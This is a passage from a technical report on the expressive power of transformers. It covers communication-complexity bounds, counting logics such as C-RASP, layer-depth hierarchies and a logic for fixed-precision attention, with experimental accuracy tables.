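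The proof uses communication complexity, which studies how many bits people must exchange when each holds only part of an input. Sanford and colleagues first used this approach for transformers. *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou, 2024) uses one-way messages to show that one layer cannot compose large functions, as in finding the birthday of someone's father. This report applies the same method to derive the bound below for the running example, a…b…c.

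Suppose Alice has a list of m bits, and Bob has a number j between 1 and m and wants to know the j-th bit of the list. Alice may send Bob one message, but Bob may not send her anything. This standard problem is called INDEX, and Bhattamishra, Hahn and colleagues (2024) use it in their proofs in *Separations in the Representational Capabilities of Transformers and Recurrent Architectures*. For Bob to always answer correctly, Alice's message must have at least m bits. If it were shorter, two different lists would lead to the same message. The lists would differ in some bit, and Bob would give the same answer for that bit in both cases, so he would be wrong in one of them.

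Now suppose a one-layer transformer can detect a…b…c in strings of n = 2m + 1 letters followed by a question mark, and that it gives the answer at the question mark. Alice and Bob can use it to solve their problem. Alice fills the even positions, writing a b for each 1 and a filler letter x for each 0. Bob writes an a just before position 2j, a c just after it, and an x at all the other odd positions. If Alice's list is 1 0 1 1, two of the possible strings are

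| Bit that Bob wants | String | Contains a…b…c |
|---|---|---|
| third | x b x x **a b c** b x | yes |
| second | x b **a x c** b x b x | no |

The string has only one a and one c, with just one of Alice's letters between them. It contains a…b…c exactly when that letter is b, meaning the bit is 1.

Neither of them has the whole string, but Bob can still compute the model's answer. The question mark is the same in every input, so Alice knows every head's query. As the previous section showed, a head returns a ratio of two sums with one term per position in each. Alice adds up the terms for the even positions and sends the results. Bob adds the remaining terms, divides, and applies the MLP. If the head's values have d coordinates, Alice sends d sums for the numerator and one for the denominator. With H heads and p bits per number, the message has H(d + 1)p bits. Since Alice must send at least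 m bits,

H(d + 1)p ≥ m = (n − 1)/2

The product of the number of heads, the precision, and one plus the width must therefore grow at least linearly with the length of the string. The width is the number of coordinates in each head's values.

Peng and colleagues allow p bits for each sum. Bhattamishra and colleagues point out that an exact sum of n numbers can take about log₂ n more bits. The safer condition is therefore H(d + 1)(p + log₂ n) ≥ m. If H and d are fixed and p grows only with the logarithm of n, the left side eventually becomes too small to meet this condition.

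For real models, the bound may apply only to very long strings. Eight heads with 64 coordinates each, as in the original transformer, could carry about 25,000 bits with 32-bit numbers, so the bound rules out a solution only for strings longer than about 50,000 letters. However, it holds for an MLP of any size and any positional encoding, because Bob may use unlimited computation after receiving the message. The bound does not hold if the numbers have on the order of n bits, since one number could then store the entire string. In this respect the result is weaker than the impossibility proof for one head, which allows exact arithmetic.

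Linear growth is also roughly what the task requires. If the width grows in proportion to n, the layer can copy the whole string to the question mark, as in the lookup-table construction, and the MLP can then check it for a…b…c.

### Why Alice and Bob take alternate positions

If Alice had the first half of the string and Bob the second, Bob would need only two bits from Alice to tell whether the whole string contains a…b…c. Alice would report whether the first half contains all of a…b…c, only a…b, only an a, or none of these. A finite automaton reading the string from left to right can use these four cases as its states, so it can detect a…b…c in a string of any length.

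A single attention layer cannot use this shortcut. Its sums contain a term for every position, and Alice and Bob can divide those terms in any way. The layer must therefore be large enough for the hardest division, and dividing the string into odd and even positions is hard for this pattern.

Bhattamishra and colleagues used the same kind of division for strings of brackets. Their task is to check that two types of brackets match correctly and are never nested more than two deep. If Alice has the odd positions and Bob the even ones, they must exchange at least N − 1 bits for a string of length N, even when both may send messages. One layer must therefore grow almost linearly with N, although a recurrent network of constant size can do the task. (A recurrent network reads tokens one at a time and updates a fixed-size memory.)

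When trained on this task, a one-layer transformer of width 256 was almost perfect up to length 100 but struggled with longer strings. Two-layer transformers and recurrent networks with a width of only 64 were almost perfect up to length 400. The difference is in the direction the theory predicts, but the bound does not explain the one-layer model's failures, because a single head of width 256 is far larger than the proof requires at length 400. Something else, probably in the training, must have limited that model.

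The argument for a…b…c depends on messages going only one way. If Bob could send Alice the number j, which takes about log₂ m bits, a one-bit reply would be enough. A layer corresponds to a one-way message because the query at the question mark does not depend on the other letters, so it contains no information about where Bob put the a and the c.

One layer is enough if the last token does contain this information. Bhattamishra and colleagues show this with an index look-up task, in which the last token names a position and the model must return the token there. They give each position a vector whose dot product with itself is at least 3/4 and with any other position's vector is at most 1/4. For N positions, such vectors need only O(log N) coordinates. The last token's query is the vector of the position it names, multiplied by more than 2 ln(3N). More than three quarters of the attention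 then goes to the right position, which is enough for an MLP to recover the token.

To detect a…b…c, a single layer would first have to determine which position to attend to and then attend to it. A second layer can use the first layer's output. *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* (2024) also uses a communication argument to prove a similar gap between one and two layers for the look-up that an induction head performs.

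### The last symbol and the alphabet

As with a…b, the test is easier if the model reads the answer at the last symbol of the pattern. At a c, the mask hides everything that follows, so the question is only whether a…b occurs among the earlier letters. Two heads can test this by finding the first a and the last b. The results so far are

| Pattern | Answer at the pattern's last symbol | Answer at the end of the input |
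|---|---|---|
| a…b | one head | two heads |
| a…b…c | two heads | heads, width or precision must grow with length |

Reading the answer at the end of the pattern is no longer enough when the pattern has four symbols. At a d, testing for a…b…c…d means testing for a…b…c among the earlier letters, so the communication bound applies again.

The bound depends on the alphabet as well as on the pattern. Consider a…b…a in strings that contain only a's and b's. The pattern is absent exactly when all the a's stand next to one another. To check this, the model can compare the number of a's with the length of the stretch from the first a to the last:

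last a − first a + 1 > number of a's

In b a a b a, the stretch runs from position 2 to position 5 and has four letters, but only three of them are a's. The remaining letter must be a b, so the string contains a…b…a. In b a a a b, the stretch has three letters and all three are a's, so the pattern is absent.

Three heads can supply the numbers. One finds the first a, one finds the last a, and one gives all positions equal weight and returns the fraction of a's. If the positional encoding also includes i/n and 1/n, the first two heads can return those positions as fractions of the length, and the MLP can compare all three numbers without multiplying by n. The MLP outputs "no" if the fraction of a's is zero. A few times log₂ n bits of precision are enough to distinguish fractions that differ by 1/n.

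This method fails if the strings can also contain a third letter, x, because a letter between two a's could then be an x instead of a b. Alice can again write a b or an x at each even position, and Bob can write an a on both sides of the position in question. The string then contains a…b…a exactly when Alice's letter at that position is a b, so the same linear bound holds.

The bound for a…b…c also needs the filler x. If the alphabet has only a, b and c, Alice has to fill every position without a b with an a, which can begin the pattern, or a c, which can end it. She would then need to send only a few positions, such as those of the first a, the last c and the nearest b's outside them. The message's length is proportional to log n, so this argument does not rule out a small one-layer model for strings of just these three letters.

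## Testing longer ordered patterns with several layers

A single layer of fixed size cannot detect a…b…c at the end of every input, because its heads run in parallel and none of them can use another's output. With two layers, the first can mark each b that has an a before it, and the second can check for a c after one of those b's.

### One symbol per layer

The simplest construction needs a causal mask but no positional encoding. Each layer has one head, which gives all visible positions the same weight.

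1. Layer 1 marks each b that has an a before it.
2. Layer 2 marks each c that has a marked b before it.
3. Layer 3 checks at the last position whether the string contains a marked c.

Layer 1 is the one-head test for a…b from the previous section. Layer 2 repeats that test with the marked b's in place of the a's and the c's in place of the b's. For the string b a c b c a, the running totals are

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
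|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter | b | a | c | b | c | a |
| a's so far | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Marked b's so far | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Marked c's so far | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The b at position 1 gets no mark because no a comes before it. The c at position 3 comes after an a but not after a marked b, so it gets no mark either. The c at position 5 does come after a marked b, so it gets a mark, and the answer at the last position is "yes". In c b a c b, layer 1 marks the final b, but no c follows it, so layer 2 marks nothing and the answer is "no".

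A pattern of k symbols takes k layers in this construction, or k − 1 if the model reads the answer at the pattern's last symbol. Patterns that repeat a letter need a small change, because each position can see itself. In Yang and Chiang's version (*Counting Like Transformers*, 2024), an a counts as the second a of a…a only if at least two a's are visible.

One layer is enough if the whole pattern repeats a single letter, such as *a*, because the layer can compare the number of a's with a threshold. Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* that a logic without counting needs 1,000 nested steps to describe a string of 1,000 a's. Their translation into a transformer needs one layer, which was also enough in their experiments.

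The marks shrink because the heads return averages rather than totals. With the formula from the previous section, the b at position 4 gets a mark of 1/4, the c at position 5 gets 1/20, and the final output is 1/120. In exact arithmetic, the output is positive if and only if the string contains the pattern. But for a string of n letters, the positive output can be as small as about 1/n³, which a computer may round to zero.

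### Two symbols per layer

A transformer with positional encodings needs one fewer layer. Layer 1 marks the b's as before. In layer 2, the last position uses the two heads that van Doornmalen and colleagues built for testing order. One head finds the first marked b, the other finds the last c, and the MLP compares their positions. In b a c b c a, the first marked b is at position 4 and the last c is at position 5, so the string contains a…b…c. In c b a c b, they are at positions 5 and 4, so the string does not contain the pattern.

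Two layers are therefore enough for a…b…c, and the communication bound rules out a single layer of fixed size.

The comparison works at every position because the mask hides whatever comes later. Layer 1 can therefore mark each c that has a…b before it. Layer 2 can then compare the first marked c with the last d, so two layers can test for the four-symbol pattern a…b…c…d. With a third layer, layer 2 can instead mark each e that has a marked c and then a d before it, and layer 3 can compare the first marked e with the last f. In general, k layers can test for a pattern of 2k symbols.

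The attention scores in this method grow with the square of the string's length, reaching about a million for a string of 1,000 letters. A model that stores every number in a fixed number of bits therefore cannot use the method at every length.

### Attention in both directions

Some transformers have no causal mask and can use later tokens as well as earlier ones. This also saves layers, as long as some heads cover only the positions to the left and others only those to the right. (A head that averages over both sides without positional information cannot tell them apart.)

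For a…b…c, one layer can then check at each b whether there is an a to its left and a c to its right. In b a c b c a, the b at position 4 passes both checks. A second layer only has to find a b that passed both.

For five symbols, a…b…c…d…e, the first layer marks each b with an a to its left and each d with an e to its right. The second layer marks each c that lies between a marked b and a marked d, and the third checks whether any c is marked. Each additional layer extends the pattern by one symbol at each end, so 2k + 1 symbols take k + 1 layers. Nine symbols take five layers this way, but nine layers if the heads can attend only to earlier positions and have no positional encoding.

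### C-RASP

All the constructions without positional encodings work by counting the visible positions that satisfy some condition. Yang and Chiang built a small programming language around this operation called C-RASP, a restricted version of RASP, which is an earlier language for describing what transformers compute. RASP allows some operations that ordinary softmax attention is not known to perform, but every C-RASP program translates into a standard transformer that works at any input length.

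A C-RASP program is a list of operations. Each operation produces a value at every position, either true or false or a whole number. A program can

- test which letter stands at the position;
- combine conditions with "and" and "not";
- count the positions up to and including the current one where an earlier condition holds;
- add, subtract and compare counts.

Only counting moves information between positions. The program's answer is the value of its last operation at the last position. The test for a…b…c looks like this:

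- A(i) is the number of positions j ≤ i that hold an a.
- B(i) is the number of positions j ≤ i that hold a b and have A(j) ≥ 1.
- C(i) is the number of positions j ≤ i that hold a c and have B(j) ≥ 1.
- The answer is "yes" if C(n) ≥ 1.

A, B and C are the last three rows of the table above. Yang and Chiang also define an equivalent logic, in which the program becomes a single formula:

#[c ∧ #[b ∧ #[a] ≥ 1] ≥ 1] ≥ 1

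#[…] is the number of positions so far where the bracketed condition holds, and ∧ means "and". A formula's depth is the largest number of counts nested inside one another, which is three here.

Besides testing for subsequences, counting can check whether a string of round brackets is balanced, meaning that it has as many closing as opening brackets and no prefix has more closing than opening ones. C-RASP can do this at depth 2. It checks the prefix condition by counting the prefixes that violate it and requiring that there are none. For (())() the count is 0. For ())()( the count is 2, because the prefixes ending at the third and fifth positions have more closing than opening brackets.

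### Piecewise testable languages

In this field, a language is a set of strings. A language is piecewise testable if a combination of subsequence tests, joined by "and", "or" and "not", decides which strings belong to it. It is k-piecewise testable if tests of at most k symbols are enough. The ordered bit strings of the previous section form a 2-piecewise testable language because they are the strings that do not contain 1…0. According to *The Σ-Chain Product* (2026), if two strings have the same subsequences up to a certain length, a piecewise testable language contains either both or neither.

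A formula of depth k can define any k-piecewise testable language. Each subsequence test has at most k nested counts, and combining the tests with "and", "or" and "not" adds no nesting. *The Σ-Chain Product* describes a similar arrangement, in which a chain of at most k two-state automata performs one subsequence test.

Imre Simon, who introduced these languages, also proved that a language is piecewise testable exactly when its syntactic monoid is finite and "J-trivial". In the syntactic monoid, two strings count as the same element if swapping one for the other inside a longer string never changes whether the longer string belongs to the language. J-trivial means that once adding letters to either side of a string gives a different element, adding more letters can never give the original element again.

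In *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization*, Yang, Veseli and colleagues (2026) give a procedure that decides whether C-RASP can define a given regular language, meaning one that a finite automaton recognizes. C-RASP can define every piecewise testable language, but not some other simple regular languages. For example, no depth of counting is enough to define the set of strings over a, b and e whose last letter other than e is an a.

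### Layers and levels of counting

In *Knee-Deep in C-RASP*, Yang, Cadilhac and Chiang (2025) proved that, for one class of transformers, a transformer with k layers recognizes a language if and only if a formula with k levels of counting (depth k) defines it. The result assumes an extra start token before the string.

These transformers have a causal mask, no positional encoding and a fixed number of bits for each number except the sums in the attention formula. The model rounds each term in the numerator and denominator, adds the terms exactly, and rounds again after dividing. If it rounded each attention weight instead, a head that averages uniformly would output zero beyond some input length, because all its weights would round to zero.

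The start token solves the problem of shrinking marks. To test whether an a is visible, the head gives each a the value 1, the start token the value −1 and everything else the value 0. At position i it returns

(number of a's − 1) / (i + 1)

If there is no a, the result is negative. The model always rounds down, so however long the string is, the result stays at or below the negative number closest to zero that the format can represent. If there is an a, the result is zero or positive. The MLP can separate these two cases and write an exact 0 or 1 for the next layer.

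According to *From Expressivity to Sample Complexity* (2026), Yang and Chiang's translation uses two coordinates for each part of the formula, plus a fixed number of extra coordinates. The transformer width needed to test for a subsequence therefore grows linearly with the number of symbols in it.

Translating a transformer back into a formula is harder, because an attention score depends on two positions and a count can only test one at a time. But with a fixed number of bits, a query vector has only finitely many possible values, so the formula can contain a separate set of counts for each value and use the set that matches the query. Each count in a set is the number of positions where a particular bit of the term in the numerator or denominator is 1. Multiplying each count by the power of two for its bit and adding the results gives the numerator and denominator, and long division then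 gives the head's output bit by bit. None of these counts is nested inside another, so each layer adds only one level of nesting.

Heads that compare tokens therefore do not reduce the number of layers needed in this class, since uniform averages can replace them at the same depth. But they can greatly reduce the width needed. A query with 64 coordinates of 8 bits has 2⁵¹² possible values, far too many to list. Altabaa and colleagues prove that some increase of this kind is unavoidable. They construct retrieval tasks with a size parameter m that one softmax head can solve with width proportional to m. Any C-RASP program for the same task has size at least on the order of 2ᵐ/m, which is already about 52,000 for m = 20. A transformer restricted to uniform attention also needs exponential width, unless its depth or precision is exponential.

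Zetzsche and colleagues also describe a weaker fragment, C-RASP₊, which corresponds to transformers that round everywhere. It can compare counts with fixed thresholds, but not the number of a's with the number of b's. The formula for a…b…c belongs to this fragment because it only compares counts with a threshold of 1.

### Strings with alternating blocks

Yang, Cadilhac and Chiang use strings of alternating blocks to show that each additional layer lets a transformer recognize new languages. The language Lₖ contains the strings of a's and b's that start with an a and have exactly k blocks. For example, a a b a a is in L₃ because its blocks are a a, b and a a. The researchers compare this to speech recognition, where a single sound can extend over several consecutive frames of a recording.

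Lₖ is k-piecewise testable (for example, a string is in L₃ if it contains a…b…a but not b…a…b), so a transformer with k layers can recognize it. The main theorem is that, for k ≥ 2, no transformer in this class with k − 1 layers can recognize Lₖ.

At the last position, a formula of depth 1 can only compare the total numbers of a's and b's and check the last letter. It therefore cannot distinguish the two-block string a a b b, which is in L₂, from a b a b, which is not, because both have the same totals and the same last letter.

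A formula of depth 2 can respond to order, because its inner counts change along the string. The proof looks for strings on which the inner conditions stop changing. Suppose a formula uses three inner conditions: there is at least one a so far, there is at least one b so far, and there are more a's than b's so far. Consider these two strings, where the dots only separate the parts:

- a a a a a b · b a · a
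- a a a a a b · a b · a

After the first part, all three conditions hold until the end of each string. The middle part of each string contains one a and one b, and the inner conditions are the same for both letters. The outer counts are therefore equal for the two strings, so the formula gives the same result for both. But the first string has three blocks and the second has five, so the formula does not define L₃.

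Inner conditions vary between formulas, so the proof needs a general way to choose the first and last parts. It represents each prefix of a string as a point on a grid, with its number of a's as the horizontal coordinate and its number of b's as the vertical coordinate. The whole string is then a path that moves right for each a and up for each b. An inner condition that compares letter counts holds on one side of a straight line and fails on the other.

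A formula has only finitely many such lines, so a large enough rectangle contains a smaller one, still as large as we need, that none of the lines crosses. We fix the first part of the string so that the path arrives at the lower left corner of the smaller rectangle, and the last part so that it continues from the upper right corner. The path can take any route between these corners, and every inner condition stays constant along the way.

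In the fixed parts, whether an inner condition holds depends only on the position and on the string's total numbers of a's and b's. A table can therefore replace the inner counts everywhere, which removes one level from the formula. For deeper formulas, the proof repeats this step inside the new rectangle. Each round adds one block to the fixed first part, while the last part can consist of a single letter throughout.

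When a formula of depth k has only one level left, the first part has k blocks. The order of the letters in the middle no longer affects the formula's answer, but one order gives a string with k + 1 blocks and another gives a string with k + 3. The formula must be wrong about one of these strings, so it does not define Lₖ₊₁.

The theorem does not give a practical length at which a shallow model must fail. In the proof, the width of the starting rectangle triples with every inner condition, so a hundred conditions multiply it by about 5 × 10⁴⁷. The formula for a real transformer would have far more conditions than that.

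When heads can attend in both directions, each round of the proof removes one block from each end. Recognizing 2k + 1 blocks therefore takes exactly k + 1 levels of counting, the same number used by the construction that starts from the middle symbol.

### The same result with positional encodings

If a formula can refer to the letter at the previous position, Lₖ becomes easy for every k, because one level of counting can find how many times the letter changes. For models with positional encodings, Yang, Cadilhac and Chiang therefore use a different language, Eₖ, which allows any number of filler letters e anywhere in the strings of Lₖ. They prove that k layers can recognize Eₖ but k − 1 layers cannot, again for fixed precision.

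The result covers three common position encodings: sinusoidal, RoPE and ALiBi. Sinusoidal encodings are the sine and cosine waves used in the original transformer. RoPE rotates queries and keys by angles proportional to their positions. For both, the proof assumes that the angles are rational multiples of π, so that the encoding eventually repeats. ALiBi lowers each attention score in proportion to the distance between the two positions. At fixed precision, the attention weights under ALiBi round to zero beyond a certain distance, so a head can only use a window of recent positions.

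The proof puts the same number of e's between any two neighbouring letters. The gaps are wider than the window, and the distance from one letter to the next is a multiple of every period, so all the a's and b's fall at the same point in each repeating pattern. The positional information is then the same for every letter, and a model that could recognize Eₖ with too few layers would give a formula for Lₖ that is too shallow.

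### An experiment with one to ten layers

Yang, Cadilhac and Chiang also trained transformers with one to ten layers on these block languages, without positional encodings. The models read a string from Lₖ and had to predict, at every position, the set of symbols that could come next, rather than accept or reject the whole string. In L₃, this set is "a or b" during the first two blocks and "a or the end of the string" during the third. The task is therefore equivalent to detecting at each position whether the last block has begun.

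Predicting the next symbol is easier than recognizing the language. Every string in the data comes from Lₖ, so the model doesn't have to check that the string starts with an a or rule out extra blocks. For L₃, it only has to check that the current letter is an a and that a b came earlier, which takes one layer. For L₄, the current letter must be a b and the earlier letters must include a b with an a somewhere after it, which takes two layers. In general, predicting the next symbol in Lₖ takes k − 2 layers, whereas recognizing Lₖ takes k.

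For each language, the models trained on 800 strings of 201 to 250 letters and then faced strings of up to 400 letters. A prediction counted as correct only if it was right at every position. The table gives the accuracy in per cent for up to six layers, with the smallest depth that is enough in theory in bold:

| Language | 1 layer | 2 layers | 3 layers | 4 layers | 5 layers | 6 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
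| L₃ | **100** | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| L₄ | 22 | **100** | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| L₅ | 11 | 51 | **100** | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| L₆ | 10 | 8 | 37 | **100** | 98 | 100 |
| L₇ | 8 | 8 | 20 | 49 | **100** | 100 |
| L₈ | 5 | 6 | 19 | 52 | 75 | **95** |

Accuracy at the predicted depth was 95% or 96% for L₉ to L₁₁, but only 62% for L₁₂, which should take ten layers. A ten-layer solution exists, so the shortfall must come from training or from the chosen width, which was 256 or 512.

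Models with one layer too few got between 22% and 77% of the strings right. The theorem only rules out a model that is correct on every string, so these results are consistent with it. The letter changed at random positions, and a shallow model may handle many typical strings with a rule that fails on others.

The theorem also doesn't explain why the shallow models already failed at 400 letters, because the proof concerns much longer inputs. The most likely reason is that training found a reliable method where a simple general one existed and only an approximate rule elsewhere. It is unclear whether models with positional encodings would show the same pattern. Yang, Cadilhac and Chiang left out these encodings because they expected models with them to fail only on extremely long inputs.

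### Three layers for any number of blocks

The depth hierarchy depends on fixed precision. Many theoretical models allow attention scores to grow with the input. *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (2025), for example, multiplies them by log n so that a head can still concentrate on a few positions in a very long string. With scores that grow as fast as those of van Doornmalen and colleagues, three layers are enough to recognize Eₖ for every k:

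1. Each position finds the most recent letter other than e, including its own, and stores it.
2. Each position reads what the position before it has stored. An a or b that differs from this letter, or that has no such letter before it, gets a mark as the start of a block.
3. The last position averages the marks to check that there are exactly k of them and that the first block consists of a's.

The position codes i and i² are enough for this. In layer 1, position i can give each earlier position j the score i·j, plus i² if the letter at j is not an e. In layer 2, a score that falls with the square of the distance from position i − 1 concentrates attention there. The numbers need only a few times log₂ n bits.

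The theorem does not apply to this construction because layer 1 performs the test that C-RASP cannot express at any depth. The construction works because the blocks follow a simple rule that a single count can check, and it does not show that three layers are enough for every ordered pattern.

The lookup-table construction showed that depth is unnecessary when width grows in proportion to the input. If width can grow only a little, depth still matters for some tasks, even when precision can grow. Chen, Peng and Wu proved this for chains of functions, in which each result determines the next look-up.

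## Patterns with gaps and patterns of adjacent tokens

All the subsequence tests in the previous section allow other letters between the letters of the pattern. The test is harder for attention if a and b must be adjacent. Any a before the b is enough for a…b, but the substring ab requires an a directly before the b, and an average over the earlier letters doesn't single out that position.

In strings of only a's and b's, testing for an a anywhere before a b (a…b) is equivalent to testing for an a directly before a b (ab), because if an a comes before a b, the letters must change from a to b at some point between them. With a third letter, the two tests can give different results. For example, the string a c b contains a…b but not ab.

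With a third letter, even one layer with positional encodings can no longer manage at every length. Two heads can test for a…b at the end of the input, but the communication argument for a…b…c also works for the substring ab. Alice fills the odd positions with an a for each 1 in her list and an x for each 0. Bob writes a b directly after the letter he wants to know and an x at his other positions. If Alice's list is 1 0 1 1 and Bob wants the third bit, the string is

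a x x x **a b** a x

It contains ab exactly when the bit is 1, so heads, width or precision must grow with the length of the string.

Two layers are enough to detect an a directly followed by a b if the model has positional encodings and its precision can grow. A head in the first layer attends to the previous position, the MLP marks each b that directly follows an a, and the second layer checks whether any position is marked. If the model has no positional encodings and rounds every number to a fixed number of bits, no number of layers is enough. This follows from Li and Cotterell's (2025) exact description of what such transformers can recognize.

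### A logic with one operator

Their transformers have a strict causal mask. An end token follows the string, and the model gives its answer there. Li and Cotterell proved that these transformers recognize exactly the languages that a small logic can define. Each formula of the logic is true or false at each position, and it consists of

- letters, where the formula a is true at every position that holds an a;
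- "and" (∧), "or" and "not" (¬);
- the operator P, where Pφ is true at a position if φ is true at some earlier position.

As *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (2026) explains, the operator excludes the current position because the strict mask does. To test a whole string, we evaluate the formula just after the last letter, where the end token stands. The running example becomes

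P(c ∧ P(b ∧ P a))

The formula, read from the outside in, checks for a c, then an earlier b, then a still earlier a. Li and Cotterell also write it with variables for positions. Two variables are enough because the formula no longer needs the c's position once it has found the b, so it can reuse that variable for the a.

The logic can define every piecewise testable language, because it has a formula for each subsequence test and can combine them. It can also define some other languages. For example, a string starts with an a if it satisfies

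P(a ∧ ¬P true)

where "true" holds at every position. The formula asks for an a with nothing before it. Subsequence tests cannot check this, because long strings of the forms abab…ab and baba…ba contain exactly the same short subsequences.

### Why the substring ab is out of reach

Consider these two strings, which begin with the same number of repetitions of ac:

- ac ac … ac **a b**
- ac ac … ac **b**

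Only the first string contains the substring ab. A formula with at most K nested P's gives the same answer for both strings if each repeats ac at least K times.

This is because P only requires some earlier position to exist. If a P in the formula uses the extra a in the first string, an a from an earlier repetition can take its place in the second. The position for the next P nested inside it must then come before that earlier a, so each nested P may use up one repetition. K repetitions are always enough. Every formula has a fixed number of nested P's, so no formula defines the substring ab.

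The same argument applies to the test "the last token is a". A formula with K nested P's cannot distinguish K repetitions of ab from the same string with one more a at the end. The first token is easier to test because P can express that nothing comes before it, but the logic has no operator for later positions, so it cannot express that nothing comes after the last token.

These limits apply to transformers because of rounding. As in the translation into C-RASP, the proof treats each possible value separately, and the sums in the attention formula are the difficult part. The softmax denominator adds non-negative numbers, and with rounding it stops changing after enough terms. The logical formula therefore only has to count up to a threshold, which the logic can do. For example, "at least two earlier a's" is P(a ∧ P a). In the weighted sum of the values, only a limited number of weights can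 be nonzero. The transformers of Yang, Cadilhac and Chiang can compare counts because their rounding rule avoids this limit.

### Automata that never go back

Li and Cotterell describe the same class of languages with finite automata. A transformer of this kind can recognize a regular language exactly when the smallest automaton for it never returns to a state it has left.

The automaton for a…b…c only records how much of the pattern has occurred so far, so it never returns to an earlier state. An automaton for the substring ab has three states: the last token was not an a, the last token was an a, and ab has occurred. On the input a c a c, it switches back and forth between the first two. The automaton for "the last token is a" also switches back and forth between two states.

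The condition for piecewise testable languages was that, in the syntactic monoid, adding letters on either side of a string never leads back to an earlier element. The larger class here requires this only for letters added on the right, the order in which an automaton reads them.

The strings in this class have landmarks that a reader can identify from left to right. For a…b…c, the landmarks are the first a, the first b after it, and the first c after that. The mirror image of such a language often falls outside the class. A transformer of this kind can check that no b comes before the *first* a and no c comes after it, but it cannot check the same condition for the *last* a, because another a could always follow.

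### When attention weights round to zero

The theorem also requires a construction for P in which every number is rounded. The obvious method, a head that spreads its weight evenly over the earlier positions where φ is true and returns 1 if there are any, fails when there are too many. All the weights then round to zero, and the head returns 0 as if φ had never been true.

Li and Cotterell solve this with a second layer.

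1. In layer 1, each position attends evenly to the earlier positions where φ is true.
2. The MLP marks a position if φ is true there and the head returned 1.
3. In layer 2, each position attends evenly to the earlier marked positions.
4. Pφ is true if either head returned 1.

The first position where φ is true gets no mark, because φ was not true before it. Positions far along the string also get no mark, because the first head fails there. The number of marks therefore never exceeds the number of positions over which a head can spread its weight, so the second head always works. If φ was true at exactly one earlier position, the first head detects it. If φ was true at two or more, the second of those positions has a mark, which the second head detects.

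In the following example, φ is the letter a, and a head can spread its weight over at most two positions:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter | a | c | a | a | c | a |
| Number of earlier a's | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| First head | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Mark | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Second head | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Either head | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

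The first head fails from position 5 on, but the last row is correct everywhere. The method takes two layers for each P, whereas counting with exact sums takes one. For 32-bit numbers, the limit is far beyond the length of any real input, so the second layer is needed only for the proof.

### Experiments with strings of up to 500 letters

Li and Cotterell trained transformers of the same kind on twelve languages, with five layers, a width of 64 and 32-bit numbers. The training strings had up to 40 letters and the test strings 41 to 500. For each language there were 15 runs, with five random seeds and three learning rates. For comparison, they trained a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a type of recurrent network. The table shows accuracy in per cent for the best run and on average:

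| Condition on the string | In the logic | Transformer, best | Transformer, mean | LSTM, best | LSTM, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| contains an a | yes | 100 | 88.8 | 100 | 93.0 |
| contains the subsequence a…b | yes | 100 | 98.3 | 100 | 99.7 |
| starts with b | yes | 100 | 99.4 | 100 | 100 |
| no b before the first a, no c after it | yes | 100 | 97.3 | 100 | 100 |
| a similar condition with two landmarks | yes | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
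| no b before the last a, no c after it | no | 90.0 | 71.1 | 100 | 100 |
| ends with b | no | 64.8 | 57.3 | 100 | 100 |
| contains the substring ab | no | 62.1 | 57.9 | 100 | 100 |
| consists of repetitions of ab | no | 87.7 | 71.5 | 100 | 88.8 |
| balanced brackets, at most two deep | no | 83.4 | 64.2 | 100 | 99.3 |
| even number of b's | no | 52.1 | 50.6 | 100 | 100 |
| some number of a's, then equally many b's | no | 83.3 | 53.6 | 100 | 86.9 |

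The transformers reached 100% on every language in the logic and on none of the others. The LSTM reached 100% on all twelve, so the training data contained enough information to learn them.

The simplest test, whether the string contains an a, has the lowest mean of the languages in the logic. The positive examples contained exactly one a, so a head that spreads its attention evenly over a string of 500 letters returns only 1/500, which may be why some runs failed.

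Li and Cotterell also trained models to predict the next letter for three of these languages, counting a prediction as correct if the letter was possible at that point. The best models reached 100% accuracy on the two languages with landmarks that can be found from the left, but only 98.3% on the one that depends on the last a. For the first two languages, a linear classifier could read the automaton's current state from the model's vectors. For the third, the vectors for different states overlapped, and even a nonlinear classifier could not separate them completely. The number of states doesn't explain the difference, because the third language needs three states and so does one of the first two.

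Without a start token or positional encodings, a model also needs the strict mask to check that a string starts with bb. If positions can attend to themselves, the model averages over one b at the first position and two identical b's at the second, so both positions have the same vector in every layer. On this task, the best model with the ordinary mask reached 95.8%, compared with 100% for the best model with the strict mask.

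The theorem cannot fully explain why the results match it so closely. With 32-bit numbers and at most 500 letters, the attention weights never round to zero, so the models could still have compared counts, which is enough to recognize a number of a's followed by equally many b's. The incorrect strings in this test had just one letter too few, which changes an average over the whole string very little. Altabaa and colleagues trained small transformers to decide whether a string of bits contains more 1s than 0s. This task also requires comparing counts and lies outside the logic, but their models learned it and succeeded on longer strings. Transformers can therefore sometimes learn a language outside the logic at practical lengths.

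### Heads that see only the previous token

Many language models restrict some heads to a window of recent tokens, mainly to save computation. Li and Cotterell (2026) show in *Characterizing the Expressivity of Local Attention in Transformers* that such heads also let a model recognize more languages, under the same assumptions as before.

The simplest case is a window of one token. Under a strict mask, the head then puts all its weight on the previous position, so there is no averaging and no weight that could round to zero. In the logic, this adds an operator Y, for "yesterday". Yφ is true at a position if φ is true at the position directly before it. The substring ab becomes

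P(b ∧ Y a)

and "the last token is a" is simply Y a, evaluated at the end token. Longer substrings need more nesting. The substring abc, for example, is P(c ∧ Y(b ∧ Y a)).

With both kinds of head, a transformer can recognize every locally testable language. Whether a string belongs to such a language depends only on which substrings of some fixed length it contains and on how it begins and ends. For example, repetitions of ab start with a, end with b and never contain aa or bb.

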